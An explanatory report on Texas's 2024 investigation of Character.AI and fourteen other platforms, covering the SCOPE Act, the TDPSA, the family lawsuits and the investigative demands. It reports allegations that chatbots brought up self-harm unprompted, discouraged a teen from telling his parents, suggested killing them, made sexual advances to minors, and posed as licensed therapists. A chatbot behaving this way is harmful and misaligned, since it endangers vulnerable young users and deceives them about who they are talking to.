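# The Texas Attorney General's December 2024 Investigation of Character.AI and Fourteen Other Platforms over Minors

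## What Texas announced in December 2024 and what led to it

On 12 December 2024 Ken Paxton, the Attorney General of Texas, announced investigations of fifteen technology companies over how they treat users under 18 and what they do with those users' data. The first company he named was Character.AI, where people talk with chatbots that play characters. He also named Reddit, Instagram and Discord, but not the other eleven. As the state's chief lawyer, Paxton can sue companies on the public's behalf. In an investigation of this kind, which comes before any suit, his office demands information from a company and then decides whether it has a case.

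In its press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Launches Investigations into Character.AI, Reddit, Instagram, Discord* (2024), the Texas Attorney General's office relied on two state laws that had taken effect only months earlier. The Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment Act (SCOPE Act) limits what online services may do with a minor's personal data without a parent's permission and requires them to give parents tools to control the account's privacy settings. The Texas Data Privacy and Security Act (TDPSA), the state's general consumer privacy law, adds notice and consent requirements. The office applied these laws to chatbot companies as well as platforms like Instagram, stating that their protections "extend to how minors interact with AI products." This was the office's own interpretation of two new laws, and the release gave no argument for it.

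Paxton also did not say in the release that any of the fifteen companies had broken the law. He called the investigations "a critical step toward ensuring" that social media and AI companies comply. Smalley went further in *Texas AG launches investigation into 15 tech companies*, a report for the news site The Record, writing of laws that Paxton "believes the 15 companies have violated".

The announcement came at the end of a year of privacy enforcement. In June 2024, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations*, Paxton formed a team to protect Texans' data from "tech, AI, and other companies"; in July he won a $1.4 billion settlement from Meta over facial recognition data. He sued General Motors in August over its collection of drivers' data and TikTok in October under the SCOPE Act. Smalley reported that by December he had also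 sent violation notices to eight companies.

### The fifteen companies

The remaining names came out over the following weeks. On 20 December Yuan (2024), in *Pinterest, others probed by Texas over children's data collection*, reported that Pinterest, Twitch, WhatsApp and the Chinese-owned WeChat were among the targets. In January 2025 the magazine WIRED published all eleven missing names after a public records request. The full list consists of:

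- Character.AI;
- the social networks and forums Instagram, Reddit, Pinterest, Tumblr, Quora and Whisper;
- the chat and messaging services Discord, Kik, Telegram, WeChat and WhatsApp;
- the video and livestreaming sites Kick, Rumble and Twitch.

These are fifteen services rather than fifteen owners, since Meta runs both Instagram and WhatsApp.

Paxton's office did not explain in the release how it chose the fifteen platforms. Popularity with teenagers cannot have been the only test, because YouTube and Snapchat are missing while Quora, a question-and-answer site, is included. TikTok's absence is easier to understand, since the state was already suing it. Character.AI is the only one of the fifteen known mainly for chatbots. The office may have had complaints or other evidence about particular services, but it cited none in the release.

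Paul Singer, a partner at the law firm Kelley Drye, told WIRED that with all its statutes together "Texas has a pretty significant hammer". In its notice of the interview, *Rumble Among 15 Targets of Texas Attorney General's Child Privacy Probe*, the firm wrote that the companies might agree to improve their practices or otherwise could face penalties of up to hundreds of millions of dollars each. The firm did not explain how it reached that figure.

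### Character.AI and its tie to Google

Character.AI's users create chatbots based on real or fictional people and talk with them, or with chatbots that other users have made. A large language model, a program that has learned patterns from a huge amount of text, generates each reply. The chat is open-ended, and nobody at Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, writes or reads a reply before the user sees it. The chatbots described in the lawsuits include imitations of a pop singer and a video-game figure, and one that presented itself as a psychologist.

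Two Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. At Google they had worked on the chatbot Meena and its successor LaMDA, which Google declined to release. The families who later sued say Google declined because of concerns about safety and fairness. Shazeer and De Freitas opened Character.AI to the public in September 2022, two months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. From May 2023 the company had a public partnership with Google's cloud business for computing power. In August 2024, Google rehired both founders and licensed some of the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*).

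Google did not buy Character.AI. When the Texas families sued, Google stressed that Character.AI was a separate company, Michigan Public (2024) reported, and a spokesman said that Google took a "cautious and responsible approach" to AI products. The families' lawyers alleged that the founders had left Google by agreement so that they could develop the technology outside Google's safety policies and hand it back later. The lawyers made this claim "on information and belief", which means they thought it was true but could not yet prove it.

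The number of Character.AI users who were minors in 2024 is uncertain. The families' lawyers put the total number of users in the millions, "with likely more than half under the age of 24", but that group includes many adults. They also say that the company did nothing to check the ages users gave, and that Apple's app store listed the app as suitable from age 12 until July 2024, when the rating rose to 17. Teenagers' interest in AI companions is better documented. Nolan cites a July 2025 study by the non-profit Common Sense Media in which 72% of American teenagers had tried one. Character Technologies announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for minors. It sought bankruptcy protection a year later, CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

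### The Florida suit

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and Google's parent Alphabet in federal court in Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide earlier that year at age 14. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024) she claimed wrongful death, negligence and violations of Florida's deceptive trade practices law, and accused AI developers of deliberately giving their systems human qualities to blur fiction and reality.

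Her son had formed a deep attachment to Character.AI's bots, including one based on a *Game of Thrones* character, with which he had sexualized conversations. According to Duffy's CNN report, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, the central allegations were that the company had no proper safeguards against such a relationship, that the boy withdrew from his family because of it, and that the service did not respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself. The case drew wide press coverage. Character Technologies introduced new safety features on 22 October, and the lawyers who brought the Texas case two months later cited these as proof that it could have done so earlier.

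### The Texas suit

The same lawyers filed the second case in federal court in eastern Texas on 9 December, three days before Paxton's announcement. Two mothers, identified only as A.F. and A.R., sued the same defendants on behalf of a 17-year-old boy, J.F., and an 11-year-old girl, B.R. The details that follow are all allegations from their complaint, *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024).

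J.F. has high-functioning autism. His parents did not allow social media at home and had set Apple's parental controls to block any app rated above 12+. Character.AI was rated 12+, so he could install it without their permission. He began using it around April 2023, at 15. Over the following months he almost stopped talking, lost twenty pounds and had panic attacks when he tried to leave the house. When his mother took his phone away that October, he punched, kicked and bit her. She discovered the app about a week later, through a message in which he urged a younger sibling to download it.

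The mother saved screenshots of some of the chats. The plaintiffs say that they did not edit the screenshots and that the defendants have the rest of the record. According to the complaint, one character brought up self-harm when J.F. had not asked about it. When he wrote that he planned to show his parents his injuries, another character's replies discouraged him from seeking their help. J.F. had two hours of free screen time a day, and several characters encouraged his anger at the limit. One generated a message suggesting that killing his parents would be a reasonable response. The complaint also describes sexual advances by a character. The plaintiffs' lawyers acknowledge that one character asked J.F. to promise not to hurt himself again and suggested that he call a hotline.

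Screenshots are stronger evidence of what the software wrote than of whether the chats caused J.F.'s decline. The complaint infers the cause largely from the order of events. It says he had never been violent before he used the app, and that the psychologist and therapists his parents consulted found no other explanation. His mother reports that he had struggled at school some years earlier, before she began teaching him at home.

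The allegations about B.R. are briefer. When she was nine, an older pupil at an after-school youth group showed her Character.AI. She downloaded it, "presumably registering as a user older than she was", and used it for almost two years before her mother found out in October 2024. The complaint alleges that the service repeatedly exposed her to sexualized conversation unsuitable for her age, and that the company collected her personal information without notifying her mother or getting her mother's consent.

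The families based most of their case on product liability law, which holds makers responsible for dangerously defective products. They added claims under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law on the data of children under 13, and the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), the state's older consumer protection law. They asked the court to take Character.AI offline until the defendants could show that they had fixed its defects. Camille Carlton, policy director of the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that was advising on the case, accused the company of "total disregard for user safety" in *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals How Character.AI's Inherently Dangerous Product Designs Harm Children* (2024).

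### How the two suits ended

Both cases ended in settlements, and no court decided whether the families' accounts were true. The Florida case got further. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed, including wrongful death and deceptive practices, and dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The ruling showed that a claim of this kind could survive a first challenge, but it is not evidence of what the chatbot did, because at that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides only whether the law would offer a remedy.

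The Texas case stalled over arbitration, a private procedure that companies often require in their terms of use. An arbitrator found that the claims of one of the two minors fell outside the arbitration clause, and in October 2025 a magistrate judge allowed those claims to resume, according to Mealey's in *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025). On 6 January 2026, the parties asked the court to pause the case again because they had reached a settlement, which they expected to resolve similar suits too, as Mealey's reported in *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026).

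The agreement covered Garcia's case and four others in Texas, Colorado and New York, and the settling defendants included Google and the two founders. Nolan reported that the court filings contain no admission of liability. The Associated Press (2026) found no specific terms in the filings and noted that judges still had to approve the deals. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the suit. Duffy quotes a later joint statement in which Character.AI and one of the families' law firms promised to keep working together on young people's safety.

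### Private harms and a privacy investigation

Paxton announced the investigations three days after the Texas complaint and named Character.AI first, ahead of much larger companies. Smalley connected the two events at the time, identifying Character.AI as the company behind a chatbot that had suggested a teenager kill his parents. Paxton's release mentioned neither family lawsuit and presented the investigations as a follow-up to the state's case against TikTok. The complaint may have led Paxton to add Character.AI to the list, or to put it first, but it hardly explains why he included Pinterest or WhatsApp.

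The subject matter also differs. The families sued over self-harm, violence and sexual content. Paxton's office wrote about permission to share data and parents' control of privacy settings, and referred only generally to protecting children from "exploitation and harm". Some of the families' complaints did involve data and parental controls. B.R.'s mother complained that the company had taken her daughter's data without asking, and both families objected that it had used their children's conversations to train its model. J.F.'s parents had set up parental controls, but an app-store rating let Character.AI through. The messages J.F. received are a separate issue from the handling of his data, however, and when the office described the two laws in December 2024, it cited no rule about what a chatbot may write to a minor.

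## What the two Texas laws require, and what courts have blocked

The SCOPE Act restricts minors' exposure to some online material, including material that promotes suicide or self-harm. A federal judge in Austin blocked that restriction on 30 August 2024, two days before the Act took effect. Paxton could not enforce it when he announced his investigations that December, which may be why his office wrote about data and parental controls instead. He could still enforce most of the Act, along with the TDPSA. Whether the SCOPE Act covers a service like Character.AI is much less clear.

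### The SCOPE Act's duties

Suppose two Texans, Rosa, aged 12, and Daniel, aged 15, sign up to a chatbot service, and assume for now that the SCOPE Act covers the service. The company owes them both the same duties because the Act, which is in the *Use of Digital Services by Minors* chapter of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, protects everyone under 18.

The company must first have users register their ages. Minors who answer truthfully become "known minors" until they turn 18, and nearly all of the company's other duties depend on that status. The company does not have to check the answer. If a minor registers as 19, the company has almost no duties to them until it learns their real age, such as from a parent's report. The lawyers for B.R., the 11-year-old in the Texas suit, presumed that she had registered as older than she was.

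The company may collect only the data it reasonably needs to provide the service, and may use them only for the purpose it collected them for. It may not share, disclose or sell the data, record the user's precise location, or show the user targeted advertising. It also may not let Rosa or Daniel buy anything through the service, which would rule out a paid subscription. A parent can lift any of these limits.

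The Act protects any information that a company can reasonably link to an identifiable person, so a chat log tied to Daniel's account would probably qualify. Both Texas families objected to the use of their children's chats to train AI models, but the Act has no specific rule on this. If a company collects Daniel's messages to answer them and then trains a model on them, it has arguably used them for a second purpose. The company could reply that training was one of its stated purposes from the start.

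The company must verify a parent's identity and relationship to the minor. The parent can then control the minor's privacy and account settings, monitor and limit time spent on the service, and download or delete the minor's data. These tools help only parents who know about the account, and the Act does not require companies to tell parents that their child has signed up. J.F.'s mother says she discovered Character.AI about six months after he began using it.

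The content-filtering duty is the most detailed. A company must have a strategy to keep known minors from sexual material that Texas law classes as harmful to them, and from content that "promotes, glorifies, or facilitates" any of the following:

- suicide, self-harm or eating disorders;
- substance abuse;
- stalking, bullying or harassment;
- grooming, trafficking or other sexual exploitation.

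The strategy must include a list of material to block, filters, a database of the misspellings people use to get around filters, and checks by human reviewers. The company must also use hash-sharing, in which companies exchange digital fingerprints of known files so that each can recognize copies. Fingerprints work well on a photograph that people keep reposting but would do little about a chatbot that writes a new message each time. The drafters of this part of the Act seem to have had user posts in mind.

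A company must also try to keep advertisers from offering known minors products that are illegal for them, and must explain how its algorithms choose what minors see. Finally, any digital service that knowingly publishes material of which more than a third is obscene or sexually harmful to minors must verify that its users are adults.

### What the TDPSA adds

The *Texas Data Privacy and Security Act* (TDPSA) treats Rosa and Daniel differently because its key age threshold is 13. It classifies all personal data from a known child as sensitive. Before processing Rosa's data, the company must follow the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which generally requires notifying a parent and getting the parent's verifiable consent. A company cannot avoid these requirements by wilfully disregarding signs of a child's age.

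Daniel counts as an ordinary consumer. The company needs consent to process his sensitive data, a category that includes health diagnoses, religious beliefs, sexuality and precise location, but Daniel gives that consent himself. If he tells a chatbot that a doctor has diagnosed him with depression, the company may well need his clear agreement before it processes that message, and accepting general terms of use would not be enough. In December 2024, Paxton's office wrote of "strict notice and consent requirements" for minors' data. That fairly describes Rosa's case, but Daniel gets only the protection an adult would get.

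The notice requirement applies to both. The company must publish a clear privacy notice that lists the kinds of data it processes, its reasons for processing them, the kinds it shares, and the kinds of third parties that receive them. The notice must also explain how users can exercise their rights, including the rights to see, correct and delete their data and to opt out of its sale.

Before suing a company under the TDPSA, the Attorney General must send it written notice identifying the violation and give it 30 days to fix it. If the company does so and confirms in writing what it has fixed, he cannot sue over that violation, so it may never appear in a court record.

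### Penalties

A violation of the SCOPE Act counts as a deceptive practice under the DTPA, which allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Crowell & Moring cites the same figure from Texas's later suit against Discord. The SCOPE Act has no 30-day cure period of its own. Parents can ask a court to declare that a company broke the Act or to order it to stop, but they cannot claim damages or bring a class action under it. The TDPSA allows penalties of up to $7,500 for each violation that a company fails to cure, and only the Attorney General can enforce it.

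Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sold the data of 2,000 known minors without their parents' permission. If a court counted one violation per minor, the maximum penalty under the SCOPE Act would be 2,000 × $10,000, or $20 million. If 500 of the minors were under 13, and the company had also processed their data without parental consent and then ignored the notice to cure, the TDPSA could add 500 × $7,500, or $3.75 million. Neither law specifies whether to count violations by user, message or day, and the total depends heavily on that choice.

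### Does the SCOPE Act cover a chatbot?

Apart from the duty to verify ages on largely sexual services, the SCOPE Act applies only to a digital service with all three of these features:

- it connects users so that they can interact socially with other users;
- it lets a user create a public or semi-public profile;
- it lets a user create or post content that other users can view, for instance in a chat room or a feed.

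Instagram and Reddit easily meet this test. A service that offers only e-mail or direct messaging is exempt. That exemption might apply to some of the messaging apps among the fifteen platforms, although an app with public channels offers more than direct messaging.

Character.AI is harder to classify. Texas could argue that it is a social network whose members share chatbots. The characters that users publish under their usernames are arguably content that other users can view, and group chats, which the company introduced in 2023, could include several people as well as several characters.

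The company's best argument is that most of the activity is a private conversation between one person and a program. The Act does not define "user", but its wording suggests a person with an account, which would exclude a character. Talking to a character also may not count as interacting with the stranger who made it.

The company could also rely on an exemption for services that mainly provide content "primarily generated or selected by the digital service provider" and whose interactive features are incidental. Its model writes every reply, so the content may well be the company's own. Texas could respond that chat is the main purpose of the service and therefore not incidental. That response is weaker if the exemption concerns chat between people, as its reference to "chat, comment, or other interactive functionality" may suggest.

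Both sides have a serious case, and the outcome may depend on how much Character.AI's users interacted with each other in 2024. The law's text fits the company's sharing and group chat features much better than it fits the private conversations at the centre of the families' lawsuits. A chatbot service without profiles or sharing would fall outside the three-part test.

The TDPSA has no such test. Under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Applicability of Chapter*, it covers anyone who does business in Texas or makes products that Texans use, and who processes or sells personal data. A chatbot company clearly does that. Both laws exempt small businesses, as the federal Small Business Administration defines them, from most or all of the laws' requirements. The agency sets size limits for each industry, based on revenue or number of employees. Character Technologies is far smaller than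 Meta, so the exemption could matter to it.

Texas has since taken its broad view of the SCOPE Act to court. On 23 October 2026 Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman (Klibanoff, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, 2026). One of the two counts alleges violations of the SCOPE Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). To win on that count, Texas must show either that ChatGPT has the three social features or that over a third of what it publishes is obscene or sexually harmful to minors. The second seems very unlikely. The first looks harder to prove than it would be for Character.AI, because people use ChatGPT mainly on their own.

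The other count, under the DTPA, alleges among other things that ChatGPT promotes self-harm while OpenAI presents it as safe, and that ChatGPT falsely claims to have human emotions. The DTPA has no social-interaction requirement, so those allegations could survive even if a court finds that the SCOPE Act does not cover ChatGPT. The suit shows how Texas interprets its law, but no court has ruled on the claims.

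### What the Austin court blocked

Two groups of plaintiffs challenged the SCOPE Act in federal court in Austin before it took effect. The first was the trade associations NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta. The second was Students Engaged in Advancing Texas, a student group; a 16-year-old; an adult who posts about living with bipolar disorder; and an advertising agency. The court issued a preliminary injunction in each case.

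| Duty | Order of August 2024 (industry) | Order of February 2025 (students) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter harmful content and keep algorithms from undermining the filter | Blocked | Blocked |
| Show known minors no targeted advertising | Not blocked | Blocked |
| Keep advertisers from offering known minors illegal products | Not blocked | Blocked |
| Verify ages where over a third of the material is obscene or harmful | Not blocked | Blocked |
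| Register users' ages | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| Limit data collection, sharing and sale; verify parents and give them tools | Not blocked | Not blocked |

The court objected mainly on free-speech grounds. A law that restricts speech because of its content must normally pass strict scrutiny, which means the state must show a compelling reason and restrict no more speech than necessary. The judge found that the filtering duty failed this test. NetChoice's *Free Speech Prevails in Texas, Court Blocks Key Censorship Requirements* quotes him as calling the restrictions "overbroad, overly restrictive, and underinclusive", the last meaning that they leave too much of the same problem untouched. He also found the duty too vague and in conflict with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that bars treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided.

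The industry groups had asked the judge to block the whole Act. He refused because they had not shown that enough of its applications were unconstitutional. He also held that the definition of a covered service was clear enough.

In *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2025), a 16-year-old who used social media for debate research told the court he worried that filters would remove material on bullying and drugs. A man with bipolar disorder feared that the word "grooming" was so vague that it could cover his posts about being gay. The judge extended his order to the advertising and age-verification duties, but not to age registration, because the plaintiffs had not shown that registration by itself prevented any speech.

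### Texas's reply and the appeal

Texas appealed both orders. In July 2026, a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, decided the appeals together in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026). Judge Dana Douglas wrote the main opinion, which gave each side part of what it wanted.

Texas won against the students. Douglas reasoned that the SCOPE Act regulates companies, not their users, so the plaintiffs had to show that platforms would probably respond by removing their posts. They had little evidence of this beyond a YouTube executive's statement that the company "may need" to filter too broadly. The advertising agency reported that it had stopped seeking grants for campaigns aimed at teenagers, partly because Paxton had announced investigations of platforms like Instagram. Douglas treated this harm as self-inflicted. The challenge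 to age verification failed because the Supreme Court had upheld a very similar Texas rule for pornographic websites in 2025, and the students' side no longer defended that part of the order.

The industry groups won on the filtering requirement. Texas argued that the Act does not hold a company liable for other people's speech, because it punishes the company for lacking a proper strategy, whether or not any post has harmed anyone. Douglas replied that the strategy consists of monitoring and removing other people's posts, which is what publishers do. If Texas were right, she added, any state could get around Section 230 by rewriting an ordinary negligence claim as a statutory duty.

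Texas's other argument relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that treated a platform's choices about its feed as the platform's own speech. Section 230 protects only against liability for the speech of others, so on this view it cannot protect those choices. Judge James Ho agreed in a partial dissent and would have lifted the injunction entirely. Douglas saw no reason the Constitution and Section 230 could not both protect the same choice.

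Character.AI's own model writes its chatbots' replies, so they are not obviously information from someone else, and Section 230 should be a weaker defence for Character.AI than for Instagram. But the more the replies count as the company's own content, the closer the service comes to the SCOPE Act's exemption for content that the provider generates. Texas would have to argue that Character.AI is social enough for the Act to cover it and still responsible for what its characters write. Both can be true, since users can share characters while the company's model writes the replies, but the state would need evidence for each. The free-speech and vagueness objections would remain.

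The panel's decision no longer has any force. In August, Texas asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the Act regulates "social-media companies' own speech and expressive products" (MLex, *Texas asks US appeals court to revisit challenge to SCOPE Act*, 2026). The industry groups opposed the request in September (MediaPost, *Court Should Reject Texas Push To Revive 'Harmful' Content Law*, 2026). On 28 October, a majority of the judges voted to rehear both appeals. Their order, the Fifth Circuit's second *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* decision (2026), vacated the July opinion and left the argument date open.

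Under a rule the Fifth Circuit (2011) adopted, a rehearing of this kind normally cancels the panel's judgment as well as its opinion. The two Austin injunctions therefore appear to remain in force, including the parts of the students' order that the panel meant to lift. The full court could restore the filtering duty, the part of the Act closest to what the families alleged about Character.AI.

### The duties that Texas can still enforce

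Neither injunction blocks the two SCOPE Act duties that Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton cited in December 2024, which concern sharing minors' data and providing parental tools. The TDPSA's notice and consent rules also remain enforceable because neither lawsuit challenged that law. Paxton can therefore enforce all the cited provisions against any company the laws cover.

The October 2024 suit against TikTok shows how the Attorney General reads these duties. Kelley Drye's *Texas AG Sues TikTok in First Lawsuit Brought Under SCOPE Act* describes a complaint in state court in Galveston County that accuses TikTok of failing to verify parents properly. Texas also alleged that TikTok gave parents too little control and shared minors' data without permission. TikTok denied the allegations and cited safeguards including Family Pairing, which links a parent's account to a teenager's. In Texas's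 view, then, a company that offers parental controls can still violate the Act if it does not verify who is using them or if they omit settings the Act lists. Many platforms with similar tools would be at risk under that reading.

Accounts differ on whether the injunctions affect the TikTok case. The Texas Tribune's *Texas' social media law takes another hit* (2025) reported that the second order blocked a section that Paxton had cited against TikTok, while Douglas wrote that the suit does not involve the challenged requirements. The accounts may differ because the same section bans both data sharing and targeted advertising, and the court blocked only the advertising clause. Douglas mentioned the suit in July 2026 but reported no outcome, so as far as is publicly known, Texas's reading of the parental duties remains an allegation.

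In at least one later case, its suit against Discord, Texas seeks age verification under the SCOPE Act, according to Crowell & Moring. The injunctions may rule that out. The Act's only age-verification requirement is for largely sexual material, and the Austin court blocked that requirement in 2025. An ordinary social platform has to ask for a user's age but does not have to verify it.

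## What the legal demands to the companies asked

To sue over any of these duties, Texas needs evidence that only the companies have, such as how many minors use a service and who receives their data. Before suing, it gets that evidence mainly through civil investigative demands, which are written orders to hand over documents or information. Paxton's office sent three rounds of them. In December 2024 it asked all fifteen companies about minors' data, in August 2025 it asked Character.AI and Meta about chatbots that pose as therapists, and in October 2025 it asked Discord about extremism and sexual exploitation.

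### How a demand works

The office can issue a demand without asking a judge first. Under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Civil Investigative Demand* (2025), its consumer protection division can send one to anyone it believes may have documents relevant to a possible DTPA violation, even if that person is not a suspect. The same power covers possible violations of the SCOPE Act, because they count as deceptive practices under the DTPA.

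The TDPSA has its own kind of demand, which has a higher threshold but lets the Attorney General ask for more. Under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Investigative Authority* (2023), he needs "reasonable cause to believe" that a company has broken the law or is breaking it. The procedure comes from the state's antitrust law, in the same code's *Civil Investigative Demands* (2023).

| | Demand under the DTPA | Demand under the TDPSA |
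|---|---|---|
| Suspicion needed | The recipient may have relevant documents | The recipient has broken or is breaking the law |
| What the office can compel | Documents | Documents, sworn written answers, oral testimony, and the company's own assessments of its data risks |
| Time to object in court | 20 days, or until the return date if that is sooner | The same |
| Who may see the material | The office's authorized staff, and others where enforcement of the DTPA requires it | Also other Texas and federal law enforcement officials, but not for criminal cases |

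Either kind of demand must name the law at issue, describe the documents specifically enough for the company to identify them, and set a deadline for producing them. The office can ask only for what it could get through discovery, the exchange of evidence between the parties to a lawsuit, so it cannot demand privileged material such as a company's correspondence with its lawyers.

A company that objects can negotiate with the office or ask a district court to change the demand, cancel it or extend the deadline. It has 20 days after receiving the demand to go to court. If a company received its demand on 12 December 2024, the day of Paxton's announcement, that period ended around New Year's Day, two weeks before the answers were due.

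In *Office of the Attorney General v. PFLAG, Inc.*, argued in October 2025, the Supreme Court of Texas explained how judges should handle these objections. PFLAG, a support organization for LGBTQ+ people and their families, had told a court that families were looking for "alternative avenues to maintain care" after Texas banned gender-transition treatment for minors. Paxton's office suspected that some doctors were disguising banned treatment in their insurance bills, and it demanded the documents behind PFLAG's statement. PFLAG answered that its documents were unrelated to any such scheme, and the trial court set aside most of the demand.

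The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the office needs a reasonable basis for its belief but not proof, and that a recipient cannot refuse just by stating that its documents are irrelevant. Judges can still protect privileged or private material and reject a demand that is arbitrary, harassing or too broad. If the office narrows a demand, as it did when it let PFLAG black out members' names, the court should consider only the narrower version. The justices wanted such disputes settled quickly and without a full trial. According to Regulatory Oversight, a law-firm blog, the ruling has consequences well beyond PFLAG. A technology company would now find it hard to defeat a demand outright, though it could still gain time. PFLAG's unsuccessful challenge had held off most of the demand for more than a year and a half.

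Material a company hands over stays confidential unless the office needs it for enforcement, for instance as evidence in court. Trade secrets get extra protection. The confidentiality rules do not mention the demand itself, which may be why WIRED could learn about the December demands through a public records request.

If a company ignores a demand, the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Penalties* (1973) requires the office to get a court order and does not impose an automatic fine. A company that disobeys the order is in contempt of court. Hiding, destroying or falsifying documents to evade a demand is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, up to a year in county jail, or both. The possibility of jail might deter an employee, though the fine is too small to matter to Meta.

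Neither procedure sets a deadline for the office to finish or requires it to announce that it has closed an inquiry, so an investigation can stop without public notice. Under the TDPSA, an inquiry can also end during the 30-day cure period if the company fixes the violation and sends the office documents showing how, as the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Notice of Violation of Chapter; Opportunity to Cure* (2023) requires. Otherwise, the office can settle or sue. It sued Discord in May 2026, and two months later the two sides agreed on a temporary injunction, with a trial to follow in 2027, according to Rowe's *Texas forces Discord to implement UK-style age verification and safety rules* (2026).

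### December 2024: eight questions about minors

Paxton did not mention any demands in his December 2024 press release. They came to light through WIRED's records request, which showed that the office had put eight questions to each company and wanted answers by mid-January 2025. No copy of a demand appears to be public. Three of the questions are known:

- how many Texas minors use the service;
- how many users the company has barred for giving a false birthdate;
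- to whom the company sells minors' data, or with whom it shares them.

The number of minors would show how many people a company owes duties to under the SCOPE Act, and how large a penalty could become if a court counted one violation per minor, though it would not prove a violation by itself. A company that could not give a number might be at greater legal risk, since the Act requires covered services to register users' ages. Some companies may also have had internal estimates well above the registered number, but these might not make any user a "known minor", because an estimate that a fifth of users are teenagers, for example, does not identify any of them. Under the TDPSA, the number of users under 13 would be more useful, because only their data require a parent's consent.

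The question about false birthdates concerns what a company does once it has reason to doubt a user's age. Barring few users is not a violation, since ordinary platforms need not check ages, but it could become evidence alongside other records. If a company had barred ten users in a year while parents had reported a thousand underage accounts, Texas could argue that the company had learned the real ages of many minors and still treated them as adults, which the SCOPE Act does not allow. For users under 13, Texas could also argue that the company had wilfully disregarded their age, which would bring in the TDPSA's parental consent rules. A high number of barred users would help the company show that it acts on false ages, but would make it harder to claim that it cannot detect them.

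An answer about who receives the data could do the most damage. A company that named an advertiser or a data broker but had no record of parents' permission would come close to admitting a SCOPE Act violation for every known minor involved. The Texas Attorney General's office had accused TikTok of this violation two months earlier. The TDPSA also requires a company's privacy notice to list the kinds of third parties that receive personal data, so the office could compare the notice with the answer. A missing category would be a violation, though an easy one to cure. The companies would probably argue about definitions, for example by claiming that they do not "share" data with a firm that only stores it for them.

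The office's use of questions is weak evidence of which law it relied on. The DTPA's investigative demand covers only documents. To get written answers, the office would have needed either the TDPSA procedure or a separate DTPA power to require sworn statements, which it also used against PFLAG. If it relied on the TDPSA, it must have had reasonable cause to believe that each of the fifteen companies was breaking that law. That is more than Paxton said in public, and closer to Smalley's report that he believed they had violated the laws. A copy of a demand would show which statute the office used, because the demand has to name it.

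All three known questions would apply to any platform with teenage users. None of them is about what a chatbot writes to a minor, although some of the other five may be.

### August 2025: chatbots as therapists

The second round did deal with what chatbots write. On 18 August 2025 Paxton announced that he had sent demands to chatbot companies, including Character.AI and Meta, whose AI Studio lets people build their own chatbots. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children* (2025) mainly alleges that chatbots pose as licensed mental health professionals and invent qualifications, and that they promise confidentiality while the terms of service allow the companies to log conversations and use them for targeted advertising and algorithm development. The office quoted no specific chat or contract term in support.

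Both companies defended themselves publicly, according to JURIST's *Texas launches inquiry into deceptive advertising and privacy risks* (2025). Character.AI said its characters are fictional and labelled as entertainment, and that it adds warnings not to rely on those called "psychologist" or "therapist" for professional advice. Meta said it identifies its chatbots as AI and not as licensed professionals, and designs them to encourage users to seek qualified help when they need it.

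These replies address impersonation but not confidentiality, because a label that calls a character fictional does not tell users who can read their messages. Even for impersonation, a label at the top of the screen may not be enough if the character then claims to have a licence, particularly when the user is 12. Character.AI could answer that role-play is the whole point of the service and that a character's claim to be a psychologist is no more a lie than an actor's line. The strength of that argument probably depends on what the chats looked like and whether users came for a story or for help.

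In this round, the office moved from specific duties about minors' data to the DTPA's general ban on "false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices". Under the DTPA, Texas does not have to show that Character.AI is a social platform, as it would under the SCOPE Act, or that the company knew a user's age. It can also act on behalf of adults and use a chatbot's messages as evidence. But it must identify something misleading, and a company can weaken the case by making its warnings clearer. A deception claim would also do little to protect minors from a harmful service if the company was honest about the risks.

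The inquiry also covered privacy under the DTPA. The issue there is whether a company kept its promises of confidentiality, whereas under the SCOPE Act it is whether a parent agreed to the sharing of a minor's data. Paxton has since made similar arguments in suits against Netflix, Meta and WhatsApp, and Discord, which broadly accuse the companies of misleading Texans about their data (Texas Tribune, 2026).

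The office kept its earlier investigation open alongside the new inquiry. In August, eight months after that investigation began, the office still referred to its "existing investigation" of Character.AI under the SCOPE Act.

### October 2025: extremism and exploitation on Discord

Discord's second demand followed the killing of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, in September 2025. On 9 October, according to PPC Land (2026), Paxton expanded his investigation of the company. The Texas Attorney General's office cited the reported assassin's use of Discord, as well as reports that the platform was addictive and exposed minors to sexual exploitation and extremist content. The expanded demand covered:

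- extremist content;
- the sexual exploitation of minors by grooming gangs;
- the rise of shooters who commit "nihilistic" extremist violence;
- the platform's addictiveness for minors.

State AG Report's *Texas AG App-lifies Investigation into Discord's Child Safety Practices* adds that the office wanted information about Discord's policies and practices on these subjects. The exact questions are not public.

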